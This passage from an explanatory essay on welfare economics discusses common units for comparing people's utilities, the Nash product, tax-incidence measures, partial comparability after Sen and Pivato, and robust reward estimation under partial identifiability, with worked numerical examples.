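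Each row is a valid common unit, but the rows give different results for X and Y. Other mixtures can produce any ratio between Ana's unit and Ben's, so the existence of a common unit doesn't narrow down their relative weights at all. Larger groups are more restrictive, because the same transformation has to work for everyone. Caradonna and Raines show that if preferences are varied enough, the possible units form a family with only a few free parameters.

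For choices between lotteries, that family contains three familiar rules:

- If a unit moves a fixed amount of probability from some outcomes to others, people's utilities remain von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and adding them gives Harsanyi's weighted sum. The weights depend on which outcomes the probability comes from and goes to.
- If everyone agrees on the best and worst outcomes, a unit can move probability straight from the worst to the best. Moving all of it is the same number of units for everyone, so everyone has the same range, and the sum is relative utilitarianism.
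- A unit can also multiply the chance of escaping the worst outcome by a fixed factor. This multiplies each person's gain over that outcome by the same factor, so it adds the same amount to the logarithm of the gain. The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the Nash product.

The remaining units combine the first type with the third. With Z as the worst outcome, the Nash product is 10 × 0 = 0 for X and 8 × 1 = 8 for Y, so it selects Y.

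Caradonna and Raines also prove that a planner who meets the rest of Arrow's conditions, treats everyone equally and compares people only in the common unit must add up utilities in that unit. They warn that several units may be valid and that their sums will generally rank outcomes differently. Choosing between the units requires further economic or moral considerations.

Requiring a common unit rules out some widespread practices. In one of their examples, three households have incomes of 1, 1 and 2, and spend 20, 50 and 80 per cent of their income on the first of two goods. A government can raise the same small amount of revenue by taxing either good. Economists often measure each household's welfare by the income it would need, at fixed reference prices, to be as well off as it is now. The sum of these incomes falls by 1.55 if the government taxes the first good and by 1.31 if it taxes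 the second, so by this measure taxing the second is better.

These money measures have no common unit. Near a bundle with one unit of each good, small changes to the bundle leave 6m₁ − 9m₂ + 4m₃ unchanged, where m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the households' money measures. A transfer that raised all three measures by t would change this combination by 6t − 9t + 4t = t, so t would have to be zero. The logarithms of the measures do have a common unit, which is an equal percentage increase in everything a household consumes. In this unit, taxing the first good causes a total loss of 0.65 and taxing the second causes a total loss of 0.88, so the government should tax the first. The richest household buys most of the first good, and its losses count for more in money than in percentages.

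### Deciding without a single scale

An analyst can sometimes make a decision without settling on one unit. X has a higher total than Y whenever Ana's β is less than twice Ben's, so an analyst who is confident that the ratio is below 2 can choose X without knowing whether it is 0.7 or 1.4.

Sen developed this idea into a theory of partial comparability. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, describes it as a weighted sum in which we know only that the list of weights lies in a convex cone. One option ranks above another if its weighted total is higher for every list in the cone. If the cone contains all positive weights, an option ranks higher only if it is at least as good for everyone. If the cone is a single ray, we know all the ratios between the weights and can rank every pair of options. For cones between these extremes, we can rank some, but not all,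 pairs of options where one is better for some people and worse for others.

A simple version puts a limit r on the ratio between any two people's weights. The worst case for a change is that everyone who loses has r times the weight of everyone who gains. The change is therefore an improvement under all the permitted weights if

total gains > r × total losses.

For example, a change that gives 100 people 3 noise units each and takes 5 from each of 10 others has gains of 300 and losses of 50, so it is an improvement for any limit below 6. Sen asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome could have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. If a million Romans each lost 1 unit and Nero gained 10, his unit would have to be worth over 100,000 times as much as theirs for his gain to outweigh their losses.

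People's choices can't determine the limit r, because they are compatible with any ratio. Pivato argues that we can make some rough comparisons anyway. People remember whether they enjoyed playing the piano more as teenagers than they do now, and they save money because they expect their future selves to get more from it. He treats these as comparisons between different minds, and finds it plausible that someone who can make them can also make some comparisons with other people. This supports wide limits for obvious cases, such as disaster relief, but offers little help when two people are in similar circumstances and have about equally strong preferences.

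If the permitted weights disagree, one can choose the decision whose largest possible error is smallest. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes this for a single person's reward. The method considers every reward that fits the data, whereas most methods pick one arbitrarily and act as if it were true. It also calculates how much harm the ambiguity can do, which goes further than the question Skalse and colleagues ask, whether ambiguity can affect a use of the reward at all.

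In their example, a simulated person called Alice has unknown rewards for three objects on a road, and the task is to estimate how strongly she prefers one route to another. Under the rewards consistent with six pieces of feedback, the difference could be anything from −0.62 to 1.02, so the feedback does not establish which route she prefers. The best answer is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrary reward from the set could give an answer that is wrong by up to 1.64. The true difference is 0.39.

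The calculation works because Lazzati and Metelli assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Without that cap, noiseless comparisons would put no limit on the possible error, because they would fit equally well if every reward were twice as large.

The same difficulty arises if we apply their method to Ana and Ben. Suppose that Ana's unit could be worth anything from a quarter of Ben's to four times as much. If we measure losses in Ben's unit, choosing X loses at most 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and choosing Y loses at most 4 × 2 − 1 = 7, so X is safer. If we measure them in Ana's unit, with the same limits on the ratio, choosing X loses at most 4 × 1 − 2 = 2, and choosing Y loses at most 2 − 0.25 × 1 = 1.75, so Y is safer. The ratio of the two totals, unlike their difference, doesn't depend on whose unit we use, but it changes if we move either person's zero.
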